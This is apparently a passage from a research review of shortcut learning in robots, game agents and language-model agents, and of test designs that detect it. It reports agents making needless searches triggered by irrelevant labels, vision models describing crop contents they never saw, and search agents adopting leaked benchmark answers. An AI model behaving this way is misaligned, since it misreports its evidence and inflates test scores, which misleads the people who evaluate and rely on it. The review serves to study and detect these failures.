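| Masks, π0.5 | Distractors or an open door, real robot | 27% → 53% | Not measured |
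| View-invariant features, DILL | Swapped viewpoints, simulation | 0% → 58% | 73% → 5% |
| View-invariant features, DILL | Swapped viewpoints, real robot | 30% → 80% | 47% → 0% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, tasks and scoring differ. Gerigk and colleagues used two tasks in LIBERO and counted a shortcut when the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl the first time it closed. Kim and colleagues used ten tasks and counted a shortcut when the robot carried out a task from the wrong group.

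DILL nearly eliminated viewpoint shortcuts in simulation, but its designers had trained its encoder to ignore changes of viewpoint. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address other cues, such as an object's starting position. In LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes one aspect of a task at a time, DILL averaged 69.1% success across four kinds of visual change, against 57.7% for the best rival. When the instructions changed, DILL's success rate fell to 2.9%, while that rival's was 70.5%. Kim and colleagues attribute DILL's low score to poor generalisation to new instructions. DILL may have stopped using the viewpoint to identify a task and started relying on the exact wording of the instructions.

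### Cameras that the robot controls

A robot that can aim its own camera could look past an obstacle or find a view that makes the next movement easier. Shang and Ryoo tested this in Robosuite, a robot simulator, using reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. At each step, the robot could move its camera a small amount in three dimensions and turn it slightly sideways or up and down. The table compares the best score from three versions of their method with the scores from a hand-mounted camera and from the best of three fixed cameras.

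| Task | Robot-controlled camera | Hand camera | Best fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table | 74.1 | 16.1 | 49.4 |
| Opening a door | 291.0 | 114.6 | 240.6 |
| Fitting a nut | 108.6 | 102.9 | 49.9 |
| Lifting a block | 88.8 | 233.9 | 122.6 |
| Stacking blocks | 32.4 | 73.0 | 14.7 |

Controlling the camera helped most with wiping and opening the door, while the hand camera was much better for lifting and stacking. No single version of the method was best on all five tasks, so taking the best of three versions somewhat overstates its performance. The scores measure rewards in ordinary runs and do not show whether the robot used shortcuts.

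Active vision could reduce shortcuts if it made viewpoints more varied and kept them independent of the task. Xing and colleagues' third object helped for a similar reason, because the robot saw the same task from both viewpoints. A moving camera might also let the robot check an object that a fixed camera shows poorly.

But a robot that controls its camera could also recreate the correlation. If it learned to move the camera left for one task and right for another, the view would again identify the task, much as the agents in the T-Maze made their location reveal the signal. MiniVLA failed when experimenters created this kind of correlation by giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint.

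Shang and Ryoo's bonus for views that reveal the robot's last movement carries a different risk. Wen and colleagues argue that imitators learn to repeat past actions when they can easily recover those actions from what they see. Such views need not harm a robot that learns from rewards, but if another robot learned by imitating its recordings, they would make this kind of copying easier.

A swap test with a movable camera could measure both effects. Experimenters could train robots with each task tied to a starting viewpoint, then swap the viewpoints and let only some of the robots move their cameras. If active vision helps, the robots with movable cameras should follow the instruction more often. But they may succeed by moving back to the view paired with the instructed task in training, which means they still depend on that view. In that case, locking the camera after the swap would make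 them fail.

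## Language-model agents that choose their searches, tools and image crops

A language-model agent decides what to observe next by including requests in the text it writes. A request has an agreed format and might contain a search query or the corners of a rectangle in an image. A program outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input before the model continues. The result may be a list of web pages, the output of some code or an enlarged part of the image.

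With such a request, known as a tool call, the agent chooses what to observe. It bases each call on the question, its earlier calls and their results, so it has a sensing policy like those of the animals and robots above. A search or crop normally doesn't change the world, so it is close to what Shang and Ryoo call a sensory action.

Engineers often train these agents with a reward that depends only on the final answer. An agent can then get the full reward even if it ran a search it didn't need, ignored an image crop it made, or opened a page where somebody had posted the answer.

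### Searching because of a label

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, built a training set in which an irrelevant label was correlated with web search. It had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematical problems, for which the agent could run Python code. In each training run, they added one of three labels to every factual question and to none of the mathematical problems. The labels were an imitation of a web index's source line, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them affects whether a question needs a search.

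The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. It trained for 30 steps with a method that compares several attempts at the same question and makes the more successful ones more likely. Yang and colleagues then gave it mathematical problems in counterfactual pairs, with and without the label, and measured

ΔSearch = P(search | problem, label) − P(search | problem)

They count a positive difference as spurious tool use if searching also gives no advantage on the problem. The table shows how often the agents searched when solving problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of math word problems they had not trained on.

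| Label in training | DeepMath, with and without label | GSM8K, with and without label |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| "Reference" | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |

The largest difference was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index line on GSM8K. For agents trained without labels, adding a label to the test problems raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

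A tester who looked only at the answers could easily have missed this, because the agent solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems with the web-index line and 84.4% without it. When the label moved to a different kind of question, the rule "search when the label is there" led the agent to choose the wrong tool, but this seldom made its answer wrong. The answer-tag instruction reduced accuracy on GSM8K more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

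### Which labels the agent picked up

The reverse experiment produced almost no shortcut. During training, Yang and colleagues put labels that suggested programming, such as a notebook cell header, on the mathematical problems. When they then put these labels on factual questions, the agent's use of Python rose by at most 1.4 points more than it did for agents trained without labels.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent learned each task. During training, validation accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the mathematical problems stayed between 45% and 50%. They argue that an agent comes to associate a label with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well.

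The programming labels might also have been weaker, so the researchers swapped the labels between the two tasks. Programming labels on the factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points. Search labels on the mathematical problems had no clear effect on the use of Python. A strong shortcut therefore appeared only when the agent was learning the task and the label's meaning suited the tool.

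The agent's improvement on each task may have mattered more than its competence. Before training, it solved about 58% of the DeepMath test problems and 25% of the factual test questions. After training without labels, it scored about 56% and 55%, so it ended up about equally good at both tasks but had improved only on the factual questions. This fits a simple account of learning from reward, in which the agent links a label to searching only while attempts with a search do better than attempts without one.

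If that explanation is right, an agent that already searched well before the labels were introduced might not learn to use them. This would weaken the warning from Yang and colleagues that agents may become more vulnerable as they become more capable. Introducing the labels at different stages of training would help distinguish the two explanations.

The effect shrank and then mostly disappeared as the correlation weakened. Yang and colleagues varied what share of the questions carrying the answer-tag instruction were factual. At 100%, 90% and 80%, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points. At 70% it had no effect, and at 60% and 50% the difference was about 1 to 2 points.

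The information in the label falls more gradually. If the label is equally reliable for both kinds of question, the two-task formula used for robots above gives 0.28 bits at 80% reliability and 0.12 bits at 70%. Reward training may amplify small preferences above some threshold, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but each training result comes from a single run with a single label.

### A penalty for unnecessary calls

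To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each tool call during training. The judge saw the question, the type of tool and the request, and decided whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. The agent's reward became

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for each unnecessary call

The label then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on GSM8K was 92.8% with the web-index line and 83.0% without it.

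These results cover only mathematical problems, where the best number of searches is close to zero. An agent that never searched would do just as well on them, so the penalty also needs to be tested on questions that require a search. The judge's instructions also class double-checking as unnecessary, so an agent trained this way is penalized for verifying an answer it is unsure about. Training also requires an extra model call for every tool call.

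The study used one model, one training run per condition and labels that the experimenters invented. It shows that this kind of shortcut can form within 30 training steps. No one knows how often real training data contain labels reliable enough to cause one.

### Cropping an image and ignoring the crop

An agent can also make a reasonable request and then ignore the result. Researchers have tested for this in models that answer questions about a picture by cropping and enlarging parts of it.

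Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, audited six open models of this type. They describe each run with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can influence what. The image and the question can affect the answer in three ways:

- directly, if the model answers from the whole picture;
- through the crop, if the model chooses a region, receives the enlarged image and uses what it shows;
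- through the act of cropping alone, if writing the request makes the model more confident in a guess, whatever image comes back.

Only the second path depends on the returned image. To separate the paths, Wang and colleagues compared each model with and without its tool, then replaced every crop in a run with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the picture, and finally replaced single crops. The table gives accuracy on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large images.

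| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, answer forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |

DeepEyes cropped about once per question and did equally well when its crops were replaced with the wrong part of the picture. In one example, it guessed that a glove was rubber and zoomed in to confirm this. It received random noise instead of the crop, but described the glove's smooth blue surface as if the crop had shown it. Thyme's result means less because the model made only about one crop for every ten questions, leaving few to replace.

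The last three models often detected that the crop did not match their request and made another. In many runs they continued until they reached the limit of 12 calls without answering, and Mini-o3 did so in 85% of its runs. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy partly recovered.

Even then, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11 points lower than it did with no tool at all. The irrelevant images, or the long record of failed attempts, made the model get questions wrong that it could have answered from the whole picture. The fall in accuracy with random crops therefore overstates how much the real crops had contributed.

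Wang and colleagues decided against replaying recorded runs with different images because the model's written reasoning in those recordings already describes the contents of the real crops.

### How much a single crop contributes

The finest intervention keeps everything up to and including one request fixed and changes only the image that comes back. Wang and colleagues measure the model's preference just before and just after the image arrives:

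g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

The visual evidence gain of a crop is the rise in g after the real crop minus the rise after a random one. Both rises start from the same value, so the gain equals g(real) − g(random). Any effect of cropping itself cancels out because both terms include a crop.

For DeepEyes, g rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so a random crop produced nearly nine tenths of the increase that a real one did. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the increase depended on what the crop showed.

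Qwen3-VL-8B had a different weakness, in that it usually asked for evidence it didn't need. In 64% of its calls, g was already above 0.95 before the crop, which left almost nothing to gain. When g was lower, it used the evidence well, and its crops had an average gain of 0.55.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the runs on V* into four groups. A run counts as "calling without looking" if g exceeded 0.95 before the first crop or if no crop had a gain of at least 0.01. It counts as "looking without planning" if at least one crop helped but the model either kept cropping after g had passed 0.95 or used up its calls. The remaining runs with crops count as calibrated.

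| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Gain from the tool (points) | Part from calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

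The "illusion" in the title is that a higher score suggests the model uses the tool effectively in general, although most of the gain comes from a minority of runs. The way runs are sorted partly guarantees this result. Because g measures preference for the correct option, a run can be calibrated only if some crop moved the model towards the right answer, so calibrated runs are bound to show gains. The same rule classifies a run as "calling without looking" if its crops pushed the model firmly towards a wrong answer, even though the model clearly used them.

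The written reasoning gives more independent support. The model had settled on its final answer before cropping the image in about 58% of the runs labelled "calling without looking", compared with about 28% of the calibrated runs.

### Checking what is in the crop

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a simpler check in *CodeV*. They showed GPT-4o each crop with its question and counted a run as faithful if at least one crop contained a target object. Among runs that answered correctly on V*, 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's passed, and the rest got the answer right without any crop of a target object.

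They then trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward for its crops as well as its answers:

R = λ₁ × (answer reward) + λ₂ × (average reward of the tool calls), with λ₂ smaller than λ₁

A judge model received only the question and the crop, and assessed whether the crop held useful evidence. Judging the model's code and reasoning had proved unreliable and expensive. The judge gave low marks to crops in which the target was hard to see, to stop CodeV from earning easy rewards with huge crops. The share of faithful runs rose to between 1.3 and 2 times that of the other tool-using models, and CodeV scored 84.8% on V*. When rewarded only for accuracy, the model drifted towards answering without tools.

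Even when a model crops the right part of an image, it may not use the crop. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing a model's first crop on V* with either a picture centred on the target or a random one without it, then checking whether the model's next reasoning step claimed to see the target.

| Model | Denied a visible target | Claimed an absent target | Right overall |
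|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes reported the target as present almost every time and CodeV almost never did, so both were right only about half the time. CodeV's training may help explain its result, because the judge checked the crops but not what the model wrote about them. CodeV could therefore receive the full tool reward for a good crop even if it then wrote that the target wasn't there. It sometimes reached the right answer after zooming again.

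Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes's training to see how its habit developed. Its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it claimed to see absent targets rose from 51.7% to 100%. As the model relied less on its crops, its descriptions of them became less accurate. The agents in the T-Maze similarly stopped using the colour signal once their routine made it unnecessary.

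If questions that need no zooming cause the problem, better questions should help. To train their model FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues generated about 13,000 questions about small details and repeatedly selected those that met the condition

accuracy(image and correct crop) − accuracy(image alone) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement and the accuracies belong to the model at that point in training. They also rewarded correct answers without tools on questions the model could already answer reliably from the whole picture.

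FaithTwI scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large images, and 71.5% without its tool. A version trained without the selection and the extra reward scored 71.9% with the tool. The selection and reward had a smaller effect on how honestly the model described the crop, since the version trained without them was still right about the target 91.9% of the time.

An earlier stage of training, on only 1,000 worked examples, mattered far more for those descriptions. In some of the examples, the first crop missed the target and the model had to try again. Without this stage, the model claimed to see 96.3% of absent targets. Directly showing the model how to respond to a bad crop therefore seems to have produced most of the improvement, although Zhao and colleagues put more weight on choosing the right questions.

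### Finding the answer on the web

A search agent that works as intended can still invalidate a test, because the questions and answers of public benchmarks are on the web. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent retrieves them during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it on six sets of medical questions, mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could inspect in full.

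Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of leak. In a metadata leak, the search results include addresses that point to a benchmark or a site with exam questions. In a context leak, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or its source but no answer. In an answer leak, the page contains both the question and the correct answer. They detected metadata leaks by matching web addresses, context leaks by looking for long stretches of shared text, and answer leaks by using a language model as a judge. When checked against human labels on one benchmark, the judge found 83.3% of the answer leaks and raised no false alarms.

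| Benchmark | Questions | Any leak | Answer leak | Score without web | Score with web | Rough effect of answer leaks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 0.2 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 30% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 0.4 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 5.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 1.7 |
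| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 0.5 |

The last column is a rough calculation from their counts. It multiplies the share of questions with an answer leak by the difference between the agent's accuracy on those questions and its overall accuracy without the web. This assumes that the leaked questions were of average difficulty and that searching without leaks would not have improved the agent's accuracy on them. On these assumptions, answer leaks account for about a third of the accuracy gained from web access on MedMCQA and very little of the gain on four of the other sets.

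Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4%, on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions without any leak. But only three of the 149 questions had an answer leak, and those three can account for at most two points. The comparison is also between groups of 72 and 77 questions, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

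The lesser leaks are poor evidence that scores are inflated. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with a metadata leak than on those without one. One likely reason is that it searches longer on hard questions, which gives it more chances to come across a suspicious web address.

An answer leak, by contrast, had an immediate effect. On MedMCQA, 19% of the agent's provisional answers were correct when it opened a page that leaked the answer, and 79% were correct one turn later. Turns without a provisional answer count as wrong. In one case, the agent found the question on the homework site Chegg, abandoned its reasoning and adopted the posted answer. Some sites list the options in a different order, which misled the agent for a turn or two.

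Commercial agents differ widely in how often they encounter leaked answers. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 questions, and Step Deep Research did so for 9. The leaks hardly raised Gemini's score, which was 99% with the web, because it already scored 97% without it.

### Searching or confirming a memory

Gemini's 97% suggests another weakness of search tests, which is that an agent may already know the answer and use the web only to check it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long, persistent browsing.

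A simple diagnostic is a blind baseline, in which the agent gets the same questions but no tools. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Across six models and four benchmarks, the average was 38.9%. Part of a high score on these benchmarks therefore reflects what the model knew before it searched.

In the next test, the agents could search a fixed library from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant or deliberately misleading. As with the random crops, the models did worse with bad evidence than with none. Their average score fell from 26.1% with no tools to 6.2% with this library, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

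*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this to mean that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and lose their way when they can't. But an agent that trusted its memory would have kept its first answer, so the collapse also suggests that the retrieved documents had considerable influence. Giving up a guess that no source supports may even be sensible. Counting how often the agents declined to answer, and how often they took an answer from a misleading document, would help to decide between these interpretations.

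The agents' search records support the claim better. More than half of their queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. Good human researchers also search for their hunches, so this alone is not a fault. But the agents often failed to use the evidence they found, as with the ignored image crops. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

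To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table shows average scores with tools for five of the eleven models.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
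| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven models but outscored five of them on the new questions. The two rankings are still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

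Human searchers who had not written any of the new questions solved 31% of them, against 30% for BrowseComp, and took about as long on both. This makes it less likely that the agents' scores fell because the new questions are harder. The questions could still be harder for agents, because obscure recent pages may be harder to reach through the search service they used than through a person's browser. The whole fall therefore can't be attributed to the agents being unable to answer from memory.

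### When looking something up is legitimate

Search agents are meant to find information, so whether a retrieved answer spoils a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how well an agent reasons through a medical case, finding a page with that exact case and its answer removes the need to reason. Published guidelines and research articles are proper sources when the test is meant to measure how well the agent finds medical evidence.

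It helps to ask whether a page the agent finds would exist if nobody had written the test. A clinical guideline would, and it would also help with a new patient. An answer key exists only because of the test and covers only the questions in it, so an agent that relies on answer keys is using a shortcut and will do worse on new questions.

Valyu Deep Research had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions, but Wang and colleagues report a leak rate of 78% for it on PubMedQA, a set of research questions based on the abstracts of medical articles. PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract along with the question. An agent that finds the article by itself has done what a doctor would want from a literature search, but its score is weak evidence of what it could work out without the article.

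The same distinction applies to software. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug as a test and has a copy of the project's full history. Programmers normally read old changes to learn how the code works. But if the history also includes the later change that fixed this bug, the agent can copy it, and the score no longer measures whether the agent could have written the fix itself.

Similarly, an agent that recalls a fact and confirms it with one search serves its user well. The blind baseline matters only if someone treats the score as a measure of how well the agent finds information it doesn't already know.

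### Defences and what they cost

Blocking suspicious web addresses is easy but imprecise. Among questions with any leak, about a third had an answer leak on MedMCQA and about 2% did on MedXpertQA. A block list would therefore remove many pages that don't reveal the answer, and it would still miss answers on forums and other unlisted sites.

Wang and colleagues recommend an isolated collection of documents that every agent searches in the same way. This keeps answer keys out, makes comparisons fairer, and lets researchers remove particular documents, as in the evidence-blocking test. But someone has to assemble and check the collection, and the test no longer covers the difficulties of the live web, such as poor search rankings and pages that fail to load.

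Full records of an agent's searches would let outsiders find leaks afterwards. The commercial systems in the study return only a summary and a list of sources, so Wang and colleagues had to match the visited pages to the questions and check them by hand. Even full records wouldn't give a corrected score. Dropping the affected questions changes the mix of easy and hard ones, and rerunning them with the leaking pages blocked takes time and money.

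Private test questions are harder to leak, but other researchers cannot inspect them for errors. Gated downloads are a compromise, but they stop protecting the questions as soon as one user reposts them.

Writing new questions temporarily addresses both memory and leaks. For *LiveBrowseComp*, trained annotators wrote each question and recorded every page they had used. Three other people then tried to solve it, and the team discarded it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Separate reviewers checked that the answer was unique and depended on recent facts. The questions are public on Hugging Face, where later models may meet them in training and search agents may find them during a test, so new ones have to be written again.

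## Detecting shortcuts by changing the test and comparing behaviour

To find a shortcut, an experimenter changes something the shortcut depends on while keeping what the intended solution needs, as Pfungst did when he put blinders on Hans. The table lists six ways to do this.

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What the experimenter measures | What a clear result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
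| Counterfactual pair | Whether the cue is present | The rest of the item | Difference in response rate | The cue has no influence |
| Crossed-cue test | Which response the cue points to | The task and the possible responses | Correct, cue-following and other responses | The agent has simply broken down |
| Out-of-trajectory test | The situation the agent starts from | The rules of the environment | Success from there | The agent's rule works wherever it can go |
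| Transfer to new items | The items | The rule that earns the reward | Success on the new items | The agent memorised the old items |
| Blind baseline | Whether the agent gets the observations | The questions and the scoring | Score without observations | A good score requires the observations |
| Replay control | Who chooses the observations | The observations themselves | Difference between chooser and receiver | The two agents differ only because they had different evidence |

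### Counterfactual pairs and the cue effect

The experimenter picks a response R in advance, such as running a web search or turning left, and tests the agent on two versions of each item, one with the cue and one without. Averaged over all items,

cue effect = P(R | item, cue) − P(R | item, no cue)

Both versions of the test contain the same item, so differences in difficulty between items cancel out. The study of spurious tool use measured the effect of its misleading labels this way.

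Suppose an agent attempts 100 pairs once each. In 30 pairs it gives response R only when the cue is present, and in 5 pairs only when it is absent. The cue effect is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points. If the counts were 20 and 20, the effect would be zero, even though the response differed in 40 pairs. The cue might make R more likely on some items and less likely on others, or the agent might act partly at random. Running the same version twice shows how often the agent's responses change by chance.

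Any unfamiliar addition can also disturb an agent, so a useful control is to add a similar feature that never appeared with reward in training. If this feature changes behaviour as much as the cue does, the agent is probably reacting to novelty rather than using a learned correlation.

### Crossed cues and a hundred trials

A cue effect shows that the cue matters, but not that it overrides the task. A crossed-cue test makes the two disagree and sorts every trial into one of three groups: correct, cue-following or neither. Then

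shortcut rate = (crossed trials in which the agent follows the cue) / (all crossed trials)

Take two agents that both succeed in 90% of ordinary trials. Each then attempts 100 crossed trials.

| | Correct | Follows the cue | Neither | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 10 | 80 | 10 | 80% |
| Second agent | 10 | 5 | 85 | 5% |

Success falls from 90% to 10% for both agents, so success rates alone would not distinguish them. The first agent still acts competently but does what the cue indicates, which suggests a shortcut. The second no longer acts competently. It may be unable to handle the new scene at all, and its five cue-following trials could easily be accidents. Gerigk and colleagues found a similar difference between two robot models when they swapped camera angles. π0 nearly always followed the cue, while SmolVLA usually failed without following it.

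The denominator of the shortcut rate should include every crossed trial. If it included only errors, an agent that made two errors in 100 trials, both towards the cue, would have a shortcut rate of 100%.

A test with several possible responses also makes it easier to tell a shortcut from a breakdown. With only two responses, every wrong one matches the cue, so none can fall into the "neither" group. An agent that has broken down and guesses would then have a shortcut rate of about 50%, which is the baseline for the honeybees' 63% in the conflict test of number against appearance. With four equally likely responses, guessing would give a rate of 25%.

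Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested colour against shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They left out runs in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, because they could not infer its preference from that path. The 89% is a shortcut rate if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, but not if the designer wanted it to collect yellow things.

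### New levels and a moved coin

An agent that succeeds on new items can't be relying on memory of the old ones, but it may be using any rule that works on both. The honeybees in the above/below task passed with new target shapes because the familiar cross was still there.

CoinRun, a simple video game, shows the same limit on a much larger scale. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on many levels and test it on unseen ones. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall, so learning to go right earns the same reward as learning to reach the coin on every level, including the unseen ones.

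Langosco and colleagues separated the two rules by putting the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The researchers counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from what they call goal misgeneralization, in which it missed the coin but still reached the end. They measured capability failures mainly on levels with the coin in its usual place, and goal misgeneralization on levels with a moved coin.

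An agent running to the right will touch some coins by accident. To estimate how many, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them a little.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, shows why such a baseline is needed. Its standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the standard agent's score would look like partial success. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava, because the standard agent didn't seek out the coin and carried on past it.

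The agent might still have been heading for the wall rather than following the rule "go right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through every time, which rules out "go to the wall and stop".

The agent missed far fewer coins in the test when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere. Agents trained on thousands of different levels had not learned to do this, because the coin was always at the end.

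### Starting the agent somewhere else

An out-of-trajectory test, such as the ice in the Frozen T-Maze, puts the agent somewhere its routine avoids.

If the agent fails, the experimenter must check that it could have succeeded. The new situation might be impossible for any agent, or might need a skill this one never practised. The experimenter can test the first possibility by starting another agent from the same place. Sorting the failures by type, as in a crossed-cue test, helps with the second. In the T-Maze, an agent that walks confidently to the wrong goal has followed its location, while one that bumps into walls is failing to navigate.

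Sorting by hand requires a guess about which cue the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues describe a more general method, which compares two explanations of a path. The first is that the path came from a policy aiming at some square of the grid, and the second is that it came from an arbitrary policy with no goal. The method calculates the probability of the path under each explanation, averaged over all the candidate goals or policies.

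Langosco and colleagues tried the method on example paths in a small grid world. When the goal had moved but the path led to its old position, the probability that the policy had a goal was 0.9999. When the start had moved and the path got stuck, the probability was 0.067. The method therefore distinguished competent pursuit of the wrong goal from a breakdown, without anyone having to specify the wrong goal beforehand. They caution that the method soon requires too much computation as environments get larger, and that a sensible range of goals to average over is hard to choose.

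### Atari games made easier

Changing a test can also make it harder, so a lower score may reflect only the extra difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by making Atari games easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one modified version the cars stand still. A modified version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and their coconuts.

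In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent normally moves up and down with the ball, so its paddle shows roughly how high the ball is. Earlier work had found that agents use the opponent's position to return the ball, and that hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour lowers their scores. The "lazy enemy" version targets this cue by keeping the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent.

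To check that the new versions were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. Scores on the changed version were substantially higher in 11 of the 15 games and noticeably higher in two. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout.

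The agents mostly got worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents tested, lost more than 50% of its advantage over an agent acting at random in 10 of the 15 games. Across a larger set of variations, its average score was still above the human reference level. Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels coped well with changes of colour, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed. The best of them, which chose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in nine games.

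Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human results make it unlikely that the games had become harder in any ordinary sense. But people had a lifetime of experience with roads and stationary cars and could keep learning as they played, while the agents played the new versions without further training. The people also always played the changed version last, after up to half an hour of practice. A road without traffic is easy for a person but may be unlike anything in a network's training data.

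A lower score in Freeway could mean that the agent was using the cars' movement as a cue, or that its network gives erratic outputs for an unfamiliar scene. A total score cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the hundred crossed trials have the same ambiguity. In Pong, when the opponent stands still, its paddle indicates one height and the ball another, so recording which height the agent's paddle moves towards would give a shortcut rate.

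### Blind baselines in embodied question answering

Researchers can use a blind baseline to test a benchmark before drawing conclusions about an agent. In embodied question answering, an early example, an agent starts in a simulated house, is asked a question such as "What color is the car?", and has to move around until it can see the answer.

In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand and colleagues (2018) tested methods that answered the questions without entering the house. The simplest useful method found the same or most similar question in the training set and gave that question's most common answer.

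| Method | Start 10 steps away | Intermediate start | Start 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent that moved and looked | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |
| Question only, nearest match | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |
| Always the most common answer | 17.15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |

The blind method beat the best moving agent except when that agent started very close to the object. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, and for many questions some answers were more common than others. The dataset's designers had already removed the most predictable questions, but this was not enough. When Anand and colleagues gave a model the last five images from a perfect route to the object, it scored 56.5%, only about eight points more than the lookup.

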